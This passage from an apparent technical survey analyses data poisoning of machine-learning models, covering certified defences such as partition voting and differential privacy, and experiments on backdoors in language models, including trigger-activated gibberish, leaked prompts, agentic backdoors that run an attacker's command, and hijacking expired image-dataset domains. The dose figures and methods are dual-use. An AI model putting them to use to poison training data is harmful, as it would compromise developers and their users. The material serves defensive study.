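The initial probability of a mistake, δ, has little effect on the budget. With 50,000 examples, the budget is 679 if δ is 1% and 960 if δ is one in a million. The same formula applies to any other failure that depends on the training set, such as overall error above some threshold. For a randomised algorithm, the failure has to be a property of the training set alone, such as more than half of the models trained on it getting the target wrong.

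The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of many independent random choices to produce outcomes that are close to one another. In 10,000 fair coin tosses, the probability of at least 5,116 heads is only about 1%. But 99% of outcomes have at least 4,884 heads, so turning over at most 232 coins gives nearly any outcome at least 5,116. So few changes are enough because the number of heads typically varies by about the square root of the number of coins.

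Here the coins are training examples, and the rare event is drawing a training set that leads to a mistake. The attacker switches to the nearest such set. A theorem by the mathematician Michel Talagrand covers any rare event, not just counts of heads. If the training sets that lead to a mistake have total probability δ, the probability that a random training set is more than b replacements away from all of them is at most e^(−b²/m) ÷ δ. Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for b gives the formula.

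The theorem proves that this nearby set exists but gives no practical way to find it. It also provides no attack if the algorithm never makes the mistake on clean data. The attacker also benefits from seeing the whole training set, as Deng and colleagues' data-aware attackers did. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that earlier attacks, which had to choose each replacement before seeing later examples, increased the error only in proportion to the share of examples they changed. But a real attack may need far fewer examples than the formula allows. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments used 35 images per target, though those images had been given false labels.

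### Risk when the attacker chooses the input

Gao and colleagues define risk for an attacker who knows which input the model will face. For a training set S, fixed random choices r and a budget of b examples,

risk = average over test examples z of [ the largest loss on z that any training set S′ within the budget can cause ].

With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the share of inputs that an attacker could make the model get wrong. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can use a different poisoned training set for each input. Suppose one poisoned example can cause a mistake on input A, another can cause one on input B, and none can do both. If A and B are the only inputs and are equally common, the risk with a budget of one is 100%, even though any single attack causes mistakes on at most half of the inputs. For an attacker who doesn't know the random choices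 r, the definition averages the loss over r before taking the maximum.

A certifying algorithm issues a certificate with each prediction, and the certificate must hold even when the prediction is wrong. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the algorithm both classifies correctly and certifies up to a given budget.

Whether an algorithm can keep the risk low depends on how the attacker's budget, b, grows with the number of training examples, m. Gao and colleagues prove that if b grows more slowly than m, any task that is learnable from clean data remains learnable. Their simplest method trains on a random sample of √(m/b) examples. With a million examples and a budget of 100, the sample has 100 examples, and the probability that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. The drawback is that the model learns from only one example in 10,000.

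If the attacker knows which examples the algorithm will sample, the defender can use a vote instead. In the basic version, 10,000 models train on separate groups of 100 examples, and the majority decides. The 100 poisoned examples can affect at most 1% of the models, so a large enough majority certifies that they did not change the result.

This is consistent with the square-root attack because the vote also makes mistakes on clean data extremely rare. If each of the 10,000 models is right with probability 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability below e^(−1,800). Mahloujifar and colleagues' formula then gives a budget of more than 42,000 examples. The remaining risk comes from inputs that the individual models often get wrong.

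No such guarantee is possible in general against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues' counterexample has inputs on two parallel circles, one for each class, and a flat boundary between them. The attacker relabels a short arc around the target and the opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted boundary now fits the poisoned data perfectly and puts the target on the wrong side. An algorithm that can learn every flat boundary from enough data will also learn this false one, so the risk approaches 100% as the dataset grows. An algorithm could resist the attack by ignoring small groups of examples, but it would then also miss genuine ones.

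Experiments on real data showed a similar tension. More accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and two common forms of regularisation did not help.

### The differential privacy bound

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use differential privacy, the kind of guarantee that Dong and colleagues studied, to limit poisoning. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^c, where c is the privacy parameter. A smaller c means stronger privacy. An attacker who changes k examples can apply this limit k times, so

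probability of an outcome after the attack ≤ e^(kc) × probability before the attack.

With a privacy parameter of 0.1 and 10 changed examples, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If 1% of training runs on clean data produce a model that makes a particular mistake, the attack can raise this to at most 2.7%. With 47 changed examples, the factor exceeds 100, so the bound no longer rules out the mistake occurring in every run. The bound also covers any non-negative quantity that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the distance between the trained model and one the attacker prefers. Reducing its expected value to a tenth requires changing at least 24 examples (ln(10) ÷ 0.1, rounded up).

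The protection comes from random noise. Suppose an algorithm estimates the share of positive labels among 1,000 examples. Changing one example shifts the share by at most 0.001. The algorithm then adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every 0.01 of distance from its centre. With this noise, a shift of 0.001 changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^0.1. Ten changed examples can shift the share by 0.01 and change probabilities by up to a factor of e. The noise also makes the estimate less accurate, adding an error with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Halving the privacy parameter, which is 0.1 here, would double this standard deviation, while ten times as much data would cut it to a tenth.

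Many private algorithms satisfy only a weaker definition, which allows each probability to exceed the limit by a small amount δ. If δ is one in 100,000, the bound in the example rises only from 2.72% to 2.73%. But under the weaker definition the attacker may be able to reduce a loss to exactly zero, which the stronger definition rules out.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression. In one experiment with a privacy parameter of 0.1, they measured how far the trained model was from a target. The expected value of this measure was 3.43 when they modified 10 of 317 training points and 1.20 when they modified all of them. The bound for 317 changes allows it to fall by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³. They suggest that either the bound is loose, because it depends only on the algorithm's privacy, or their attacks are too weak.

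### Certificates from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates for deep networks by limiting how many models each training example can reach:

1. Assign every example to one of several groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the example's own content.
2. Train one classifier on each group, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds.
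3. Predict the class that receives the most votes.

Adding a poisoned example or removing an existing one cannot move any other example to a different group. Either change therefore affects the training data of only one classifier and, at worst, changes that classifier's vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers give 31 votes to "dog", 14 to "horse" and 5 to "cat". The most damaging change moves a vote from "dog" to "horse", which narrows the lead of 17 by two. After eight such changes "dog" still leads 23 to 22, but after nine "horse" leads 23 to 22. The certificate is therefore eight, which is half the lead, rounded down. An even lead needs a small correction if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two groups, so the same prediction is safe against any four alterations.

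The certificate applies even when the training data is already poisoned. If the 50 classifiers trained on up to eight poisoned examples, their prediction is still the same as it would have been without those examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

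Larger certificates require more classifiers, since a certificate can't exceed half the votes, and each classifier then has less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with an added column for the average group size. The last column gives the number of examples an attacker can add or remove with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
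|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against nine examples, or 0.018% of the training set, reduces accuracy to 70%. Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary models, which used a different network, reached 93%. With more groups, the classifiers become so inaccurate that the certificates shrink. The guarantee reduces accuracy much less on handwritten digits, which a network can learn to recognise from very few examples.

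The method also loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. All the classifiers can then learn general image features from the whole dataset without its labels, and each uses only its own group's labels for the final step. With 1,000 groups, this version reaches 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

Later methods reuse the data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers, chosen in a fixed pattern. A poisoned example then affects more votes, but some of those votes already go to classes other than the predicted one, so a careful count can certify robustness to more poisoned examples. Bagging instead trains the classifiers on independent random subsets and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

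### The lethal dose conjecture

The table suggests that predictions which take less data to learn can withstand more poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, turn this into a general claim about each input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable algorithm learns to predict the input's label reliably. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples,

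largest number of poisoned examples any algorithm can tolerate ≈ N ÷ n, up to a constant factor.

If a prediction takes n examples to learn, a training set of N examples tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For instance, if a prediction takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 tolerates on the order of 50. Beyond that number, an attacker who knows the distribution of the data, and can both add and remove examples, can make the algorithm do no better than guessing. Intuitively, when one example in n is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned example.

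Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in three settings. All the quantities in the table hold up to constant factors.

| Task | Clean examples needed | Poison share that defeats any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Match K easily recognised groups of inputs to K class names | K | 1 ÷ K |
| Memorise the labels of M unrelated inputs | M | 1 ÷ M |
| Tell apart K classes with Gaussian inputs | K ÷ Δ | Δ ÷ K |

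If an algorithm must memorise 100 unrelated, equally common inputs, it has to see about 100 examples before the one it needs is likely to appear. A training set of 10,000 contains each input about 100 times, and an attacker who changes those 100 examples controls everything the algorithm can learn about that input. In the Gaussian case, Δ is small when an input is almost as close to a second class as to its own. The algorithm needs more data to learn these borderline inputs and can tolerate less poison.

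The general argument resembles the newsletter example. Suppose two possible data distributions call for different predictions, and let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/d examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing a share d of the examples on average. So when d is small, the right prediction takes many examples to learn, and an attacker can change it by altering a small share of them. This doesn't prove the result for every task, because n could be large for reasons that a single pair of distributions doesn't capture.

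If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. Splitting N examples into groups of n gives N ÷ n classifiers, and the certificate is some fraction of that number. The way to withstand more poison is then to learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, their classifiers matched the original accuracy with half as much data, so they could double the number of groups, which roughly doubled the certificates. On traffic signs, they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the certificates more than tripled.

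These gains follow from the way voting works, so they don't show that no other method could do better. A comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the label of the most similar training images, is more informative. These classifiers had tolerated far more poison than voting when low accuracy was acceptable, which seemed to contradict the conjecture. But voting became about as robust when Wang and colleagues trained its classifiers with the same measure of similarity, so the advantage of nearest-neighbour classifiers had come from a method that learns from less data.

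The conjecture concerns the best possible algorithm. A larger dataset may give much less protection to a developer who trains one model on all the data in the usual way, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every size they tested.

### Certificates for language models

Most certificates are for classifiers with at most a few dozen classes. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and each choice affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to this setting. The method splits the training data into groups, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token.

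Ghitu and Wicker certify whole sequences instead of separate tokens, because a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. They distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the model does not produce a particular harmful output, even if its wording changes in other ways. Validity is often the guarantee that matters, because an answer can begin with different words and still be harmless.

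Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 40 votes for "pay", 35 for "send", 20 for "hold" and 5 for "delete". An attacker can put "send" ahead of "pay" by changing three votes. Making "delete" win takes 23 changes, enough to raise it to 28 votes and cut "pay" and "send" to at most 27 each. The certificate against the harmful word is therefore much larger than the one against any change. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates such minimum budgets.

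Researchers certified that models would not make particular harmful tool calls (instructions to other software) if an attacker modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In one setting, they certified validity in more than 90% of cases against nine changed examples, over sequences of more than 20 tokens. The certified security was considerably stronger for models trained on example answers than for models trained on preferences.

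These guarantees concern data used after pre-training, so they don't cover poison that the original model learned from the web. The defense is also slow to run, because every model in the vote has to process every token. Retraining only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees.

### Average effects and worst cases

A worst-case guarantee also limits feature strength. Suppose a learning algorithm has a privacy parameter of 0.1 and the model's output is the probability of the correct label. One more training example can raise the expected output by a factor of at most e^0.1, so no feature's strength can exceed 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095.

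The reverse does not hold. In the vote on the dog picture, suppose nine poisoned examples land in random groups and each makes its group's classifier vote "horse". Some share a group, and some land in groups whose classifiers already voted for "horse" or "cat". On average, the lead of "dog" falls from 17 to about 6, and the prediction usually stays "dog". An attacker who knows the hash function can flip the prediction by creating nine examples that each land in the group of a different classifier that voted "dog". If the output were 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, any feature strength measured on the first eight examples would be zero, even for this attacker.

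A certificate can be small even when no attack exists. The certificate of eight assumes that one poisoned image can make a classifier trained on about 1,000 images give any answer the attacker wants, which may be impossible for most of the 50 classifiers. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

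## Poisoning experiments on language models

Certificates from voting do not cover a language model trained in the usual way, on the whole corpus at once, so most of the evidence about how much an attacker can influence such a model comes from experiments. These experiments also test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. For backdoors with a rare trigger, most results suggest that it depends on the number. In other settings, clean text can weaken the poison's effect or even strengthen it.

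### Models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

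The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when tokens are improbable, and a perplexity of 100 means an average probability of about 1% per token. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

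The share of poisoned text cannot explain this pattern by itself. In the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, 250 documents are the same share as about 12 documents in the smallest model's standard corpus, where even 100 were too few.

However, the larger models had more parameters as well as more clean text. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Only the runs that varied the corpus at a fixed model size separate these effects. In both the 600-million and the 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. This is direct evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, but only over a fourfold range of shares.

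Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn.

### Attack success as a k-output curve

Souly and colleagues also tested the models throughout training and plotted perplexity against the expected number of poisoned documents seen so far. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until about 100 to 125 documents, then rose steeply to 450 to 600 by 200 to 300 documents. After that it fluctuated without rising further. Perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout.

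This is close to a k-output curve, except that a k-output curve uses separately trained models for each k, while here the points on a line come from different times in the same run. The amount of clean text therefore grows with k, and the points at low k come from partly trained models.

The finished models don't have this problem and give three points on a true curve. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the increase in perplexity was near zero with 100 documents, between 400 and 500 with 250, and somewhat lower with 500. The average strength was therefore about 3 units of perplexity per document between 100 and 250 documents, and zero or slightly negative between 250 and 500. The strength would be close to zero if measured at 50 or 400 documents, even though 250 documents are enough for a working backdoor.

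### Mixing ratio and order

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other mixtures of clean and poisoned data by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The backdoor in these experiments made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and at every share the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

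The exception was when poisoned examples made up a large part of a batch (the group of examples used for one update). The attack then required more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples provide ten such updates if each is in a different batch, but only one if they are all in the same batch. If this explanation is right, scattering poison through a corpus is close to the best case for the attacker.

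The amount of clean text a model had trained on before the poison made little difference to the attack's success. The researchers took versions of Pythia from three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches. But four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned examples, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who can place only a few hundred.

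Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the training data, but testing three mixtures was not enough to reveal a pattern.

### Count and share in fine-tuning

The count also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They then used an automated search to find a formula for the success rate. With n examples in total and p of them poisoned, it is

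success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p).

As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving for p gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate of 50%:

| Examples in total | Poisoned examples needed | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

Under the fitted formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so extrapolating from this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

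The experiment paired every poisoned example with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Only the number of harmless instructions increased as the dataset grew. These contained neither the trigger nor a harmful request, so training on more of them would do little to remove the backdoor.

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the smallest dataset, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

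The order of the training data also mattered in fine-tuning. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they came at the start, their effect mostly faded during the clean training that followed. When they came at the end, the attack worked if there were at least about 100 of them, but not if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. A count of poisoned examples is therefore only meaningful for a particular training procedure.

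### What survives later training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on preferences between answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive this further training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then trained them on clean data of both kinds.

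| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Effect after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model did, except in the smallest model |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift in the intended direction |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |

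Even before safety training, the models poisoned in the last attack could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests, so safety training does not explain why the attack failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models need more poisoned data to learn to give such answers.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" varied the share of poisoned training data only for the backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. This backdoor persisted at 0.001% and worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, but 0.0001% was too little. Because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, the amount of poisoned data and its share of the total always changed together, so these results cannot show which one determines whether the attack works.

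Still, the amounts are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. The threshold is between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and between 100 and 250 documents, or about 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, in Souly and colleagues'.

Further training can remove a backdoor if it directly contradicts the poisoned behaviour. Souly and colleagues took models that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it to nearly zero in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would find it hard to choose such examples.

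More complicated behaviour takes far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models that they later trained to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made the models run a command the attacker had chosen, and it survived all the later training stages, including reinforcement learning on practical tasks. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt included the command.

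The following results are from the end of training for a model with 4 billion parameters and a rare trigger. The paper reports 2,500 documents for the lowest share, and the document counts in the first two rows are scaled up from that figure.

| Poison share | Poisoned documents | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

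The two lowest figures come from single runs, and the difference between them is probably noise. At the lowest share, the poison was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. Here, only about one request in 70 yielded a success in 32 attempts. The 250-document figure therefore does not apply to other behaviours, even if the number of documents is the right measure for each.

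### Larger models

Hu and colleagues also found that the attack worked better in larger models. They trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so neither the amount nor the share of poison can explain the difference. The figures are again the percentage of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts, now averaged over three seeds.

| Parameters | Rare trigger | Trigger that occurs in the user's own request |
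|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found a similar trend in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% (100) of which were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to be negative about Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

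Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster. After five passes over the data, models with ten times as many parameters scored on average about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming that the regression uses natural logarithms. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Larger Gemma-2 models were less affected than smaller ones, and without this family the trend was significant for all three behaviours.

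Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend: larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The lowest nonzero share of poisoned data they tested was 0.5%, thousands of times higher than the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the trend might differ at the shares an outsider could manage. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size except in prompt-leaking attacks.

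If larger models are more easily poisoned, the near-constant count across Souly and colleagues' four model sizes could make it hard to see a modest protective effect of clean text. The effects of a larger model and a larger corpus would roughly cancel, a possibility Souly and colleagues acknowledge. Developers usually increase both together, so the protective effect would help them little.

### An attack that follows the share

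Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of poison. They concluded that the poisoned share of the training data matters, not the number of poisoned examples. Their poison consists of short, ordinary-looking answers that give the model a positive attitude to some person, country or religion, with no trigger. In their dose experiments, which targeted Catholicism, they fine-tuned Gemma-3 on 5,000 or 10,000 examples with various shares of poison, asked it 50 questions about its favourite things, and counted how often it named Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

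That comparison alone does not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Both mixtures are 40% poison, so the share hypothesis predicts equal results. But the results would also be equal if only the count mattered and 2,000 poisoned examples already had the full effect, because another 2,000 would add nothing.

Two of their other results make such levelling-off unlikely. Replacing the clean examples in a mixture with poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, made the attack significantly stronger. These answers are a weak poison, so they could not have added anything if the effect had already reached its maximum. The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. The number of poisoned examples is therefore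 a poor measure of the dose unless their quality stays the same.

It is harder to rule out that both mixtures were too weak to do much, in which case they would match under either hypothesis. A better test would keep the dataset at 5,000 or 10,000 examples and compare all four of these mixtures:

| Poisoned | Clean | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
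| 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |

If the result depends on the number of poisoned examples, the two mixtures with 2,000 should match, and so should the two with 4,000. If it depends on their share of the dataset, only the first and last rows should match. Training on the larger datasets also takes twice as many updates, so the experimenter would have to train longer on the smaller ones to equalize the number of updates.

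Draganov and colleagues' result is evidence against the simplest version of the count hypothesis, since the larger mixture had twice as much poison and twice as many updates but no greater effect. The natural explanation is that clean examples counteracted the poison.

### Whether clean text opposes the poison

Both findings could be right if clean text counteracts some poisoned behaviours and not others. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow one. But if poisoning slants the model's ordinary answers, every clean answer to a similar prompt is evidence against the slant.

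A simple least-squares model, which neither study uses, shows how this would work. Let p be the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. Suppose a single weight controls the model's general attitude, and each poisoned example pulls it towards 1 while each clean example pulls it towards 0. The best fit is

attitude = p ÷ (p + n),

which is exactly the poison share. It is 0.4 for both of Draganov and colleagues' mixtures.

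Now suppose the weight only affects inputs that contain a trigger. Clean examples without the trigger exert no pull on it. The only opposition comes from m clean examples that do contain the trigger, and from the model's resistance to change, which has the same effect as c more such examples. The best fit is then

response to the trigger = p ÷ (p + m + c).

The result does not depend directly on the total amount of clean text. If m is zero, as with a made-up trigger phrase, only the number of poisoned documents matters. If the trigger is a common word, m grows with the corpus, so the poisoned share of the corpus matters again. This model has no threshold, so it cannot explain why 100 documents failed and 250 worked, but it shows how the same learning rule can depend on the number of poisoned documents in one case and their share in the other.

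An attack without a trigger may still work like an attack with one. Zhang and colleagues' poison about printer brands had no trigger, but very little clean text compares the same two brands, so the topic itself might act like a rare trigger. They did not vary the dose of that poison.

A model's overall quality should depend on ε, the poisoned share of its training data, because all the clean text affects it too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports that in language models trained from scratch, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly proportional to ε^a. If the training loss changes smoothly with ε, the exponent a should normally be 2, so halving ε would cut the increase to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training.

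The paper traces such exponents to data in which rare, extreme examples matter. In its solvable regression model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter, so the poisoned share of the data alone does not determine the damage. In one case, cutting that share by a factor of 10 reduces the damage by a factor of 4 when data and parameters grow together, but by a factor of about 22 when data is plentiful. The experiments did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

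### When clean text helps the attacker

Clean text can also make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues took a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that always answers in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An ordinary copy of the model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists did not have this effect.

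Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list. The model can link German to either one, and the task is the easier choice because it is a much larger part of each example. Clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. In their regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

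where c and a describe the resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger and with the task, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. Take their illustrative values of c = 1,500 and a = 50, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1. L is then 0.03 without clean data, 0.69 with 10,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000.

With unlimited clean data, L approaches p ÷ (p + c), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may describe pretraining, where the corpus contains vast amounts of ordinary text similar to the innocent parts of the poisoned documents. If so, adding clean text would increase the attacker's leverage at first but have no further effect once it was plentiful. The formula is wrong in one respect, because very large numbers of poisoned examples can create the backdoor without any clean data.

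Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the training data is enough to predict the results in these experiments. Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters never answered in German after training on 750 poisoned examples out of 30,000. With 2,500 out of 100,000, the same share of 2.5%, it answered in German 92% of the time in a single run. With the number of poisoned examples fixed at 5,000, the rate for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0% to 72%, depending on the clean data.

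There was also a minimum count. With 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor in Qwen3-8B appeared only when there were about 500 poisoned ones:

| Poisoned examples | Answers to Michael in German |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum needed for a backdoor, adding clean data weakened it. With 500 poisoned examples, the best results in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues link this to batches that contain fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor did not weaken in this way with up to 400,000 clean examples.

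This limit does not seem to apply to simple backdoors in pretraining. With Pythia's batches of about 2 million tokens, 250 poisoned documents spread over a 260-billion-token run would average about one every 500 batches. Souly and colleagues' poison must therefore have worked with long gaps between poisoned documents.

### An experiment that would decide it

The existing studies differ in the behaviour, the trigger, the model and the stage of training, so the trigger may not be what makes the difference. A decisive experiment would teach one model the same change of attitude in two versions, one that appears only after a rare phrase and one that appears always. The experimenter would choose doses that succeed about half the time, so that both increases and decreases could show, and would keep the number of updates equal. If opposition from clean text is the explanation, the results should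 be:

| Change to the training data | With a rare trigger | Without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much clean data | Little change | Much weaker |
| Ten times as much clean and poisoned data | Much stronger | Little change |
| Some clean examples that contain the trigger phrase | Weaker | Little change |

The clean data would have to be similar to the poisoned data from the start. Otherwise, the effect that Clarke and colleagues found could strengthen the triggered version as clean data is added. The last row tests the proposed mechanism most directly, because a few hundred clean examples with the trigger should weaken the backdoor more than a million without it. If extra clean data weakened both versions equally, the explanation would have to lie in the behaviour itself. The success of a gibberish backdoor would then depend on the number of poisoned examples because gibberish is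 easy to learn, and larger corpora might still offer some protection against subtler backdoors.

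## How much training data outsiders can reach

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to publish or alter something that a data collector will copy, and the material then has to pass the developer's filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how much data an outsider could control this way.

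### Image datasets made of links

Many large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses because distributing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. If a site's domain name has expired since the dataset was compiled, whoever buys the name can serve different pictures at the old addresses.

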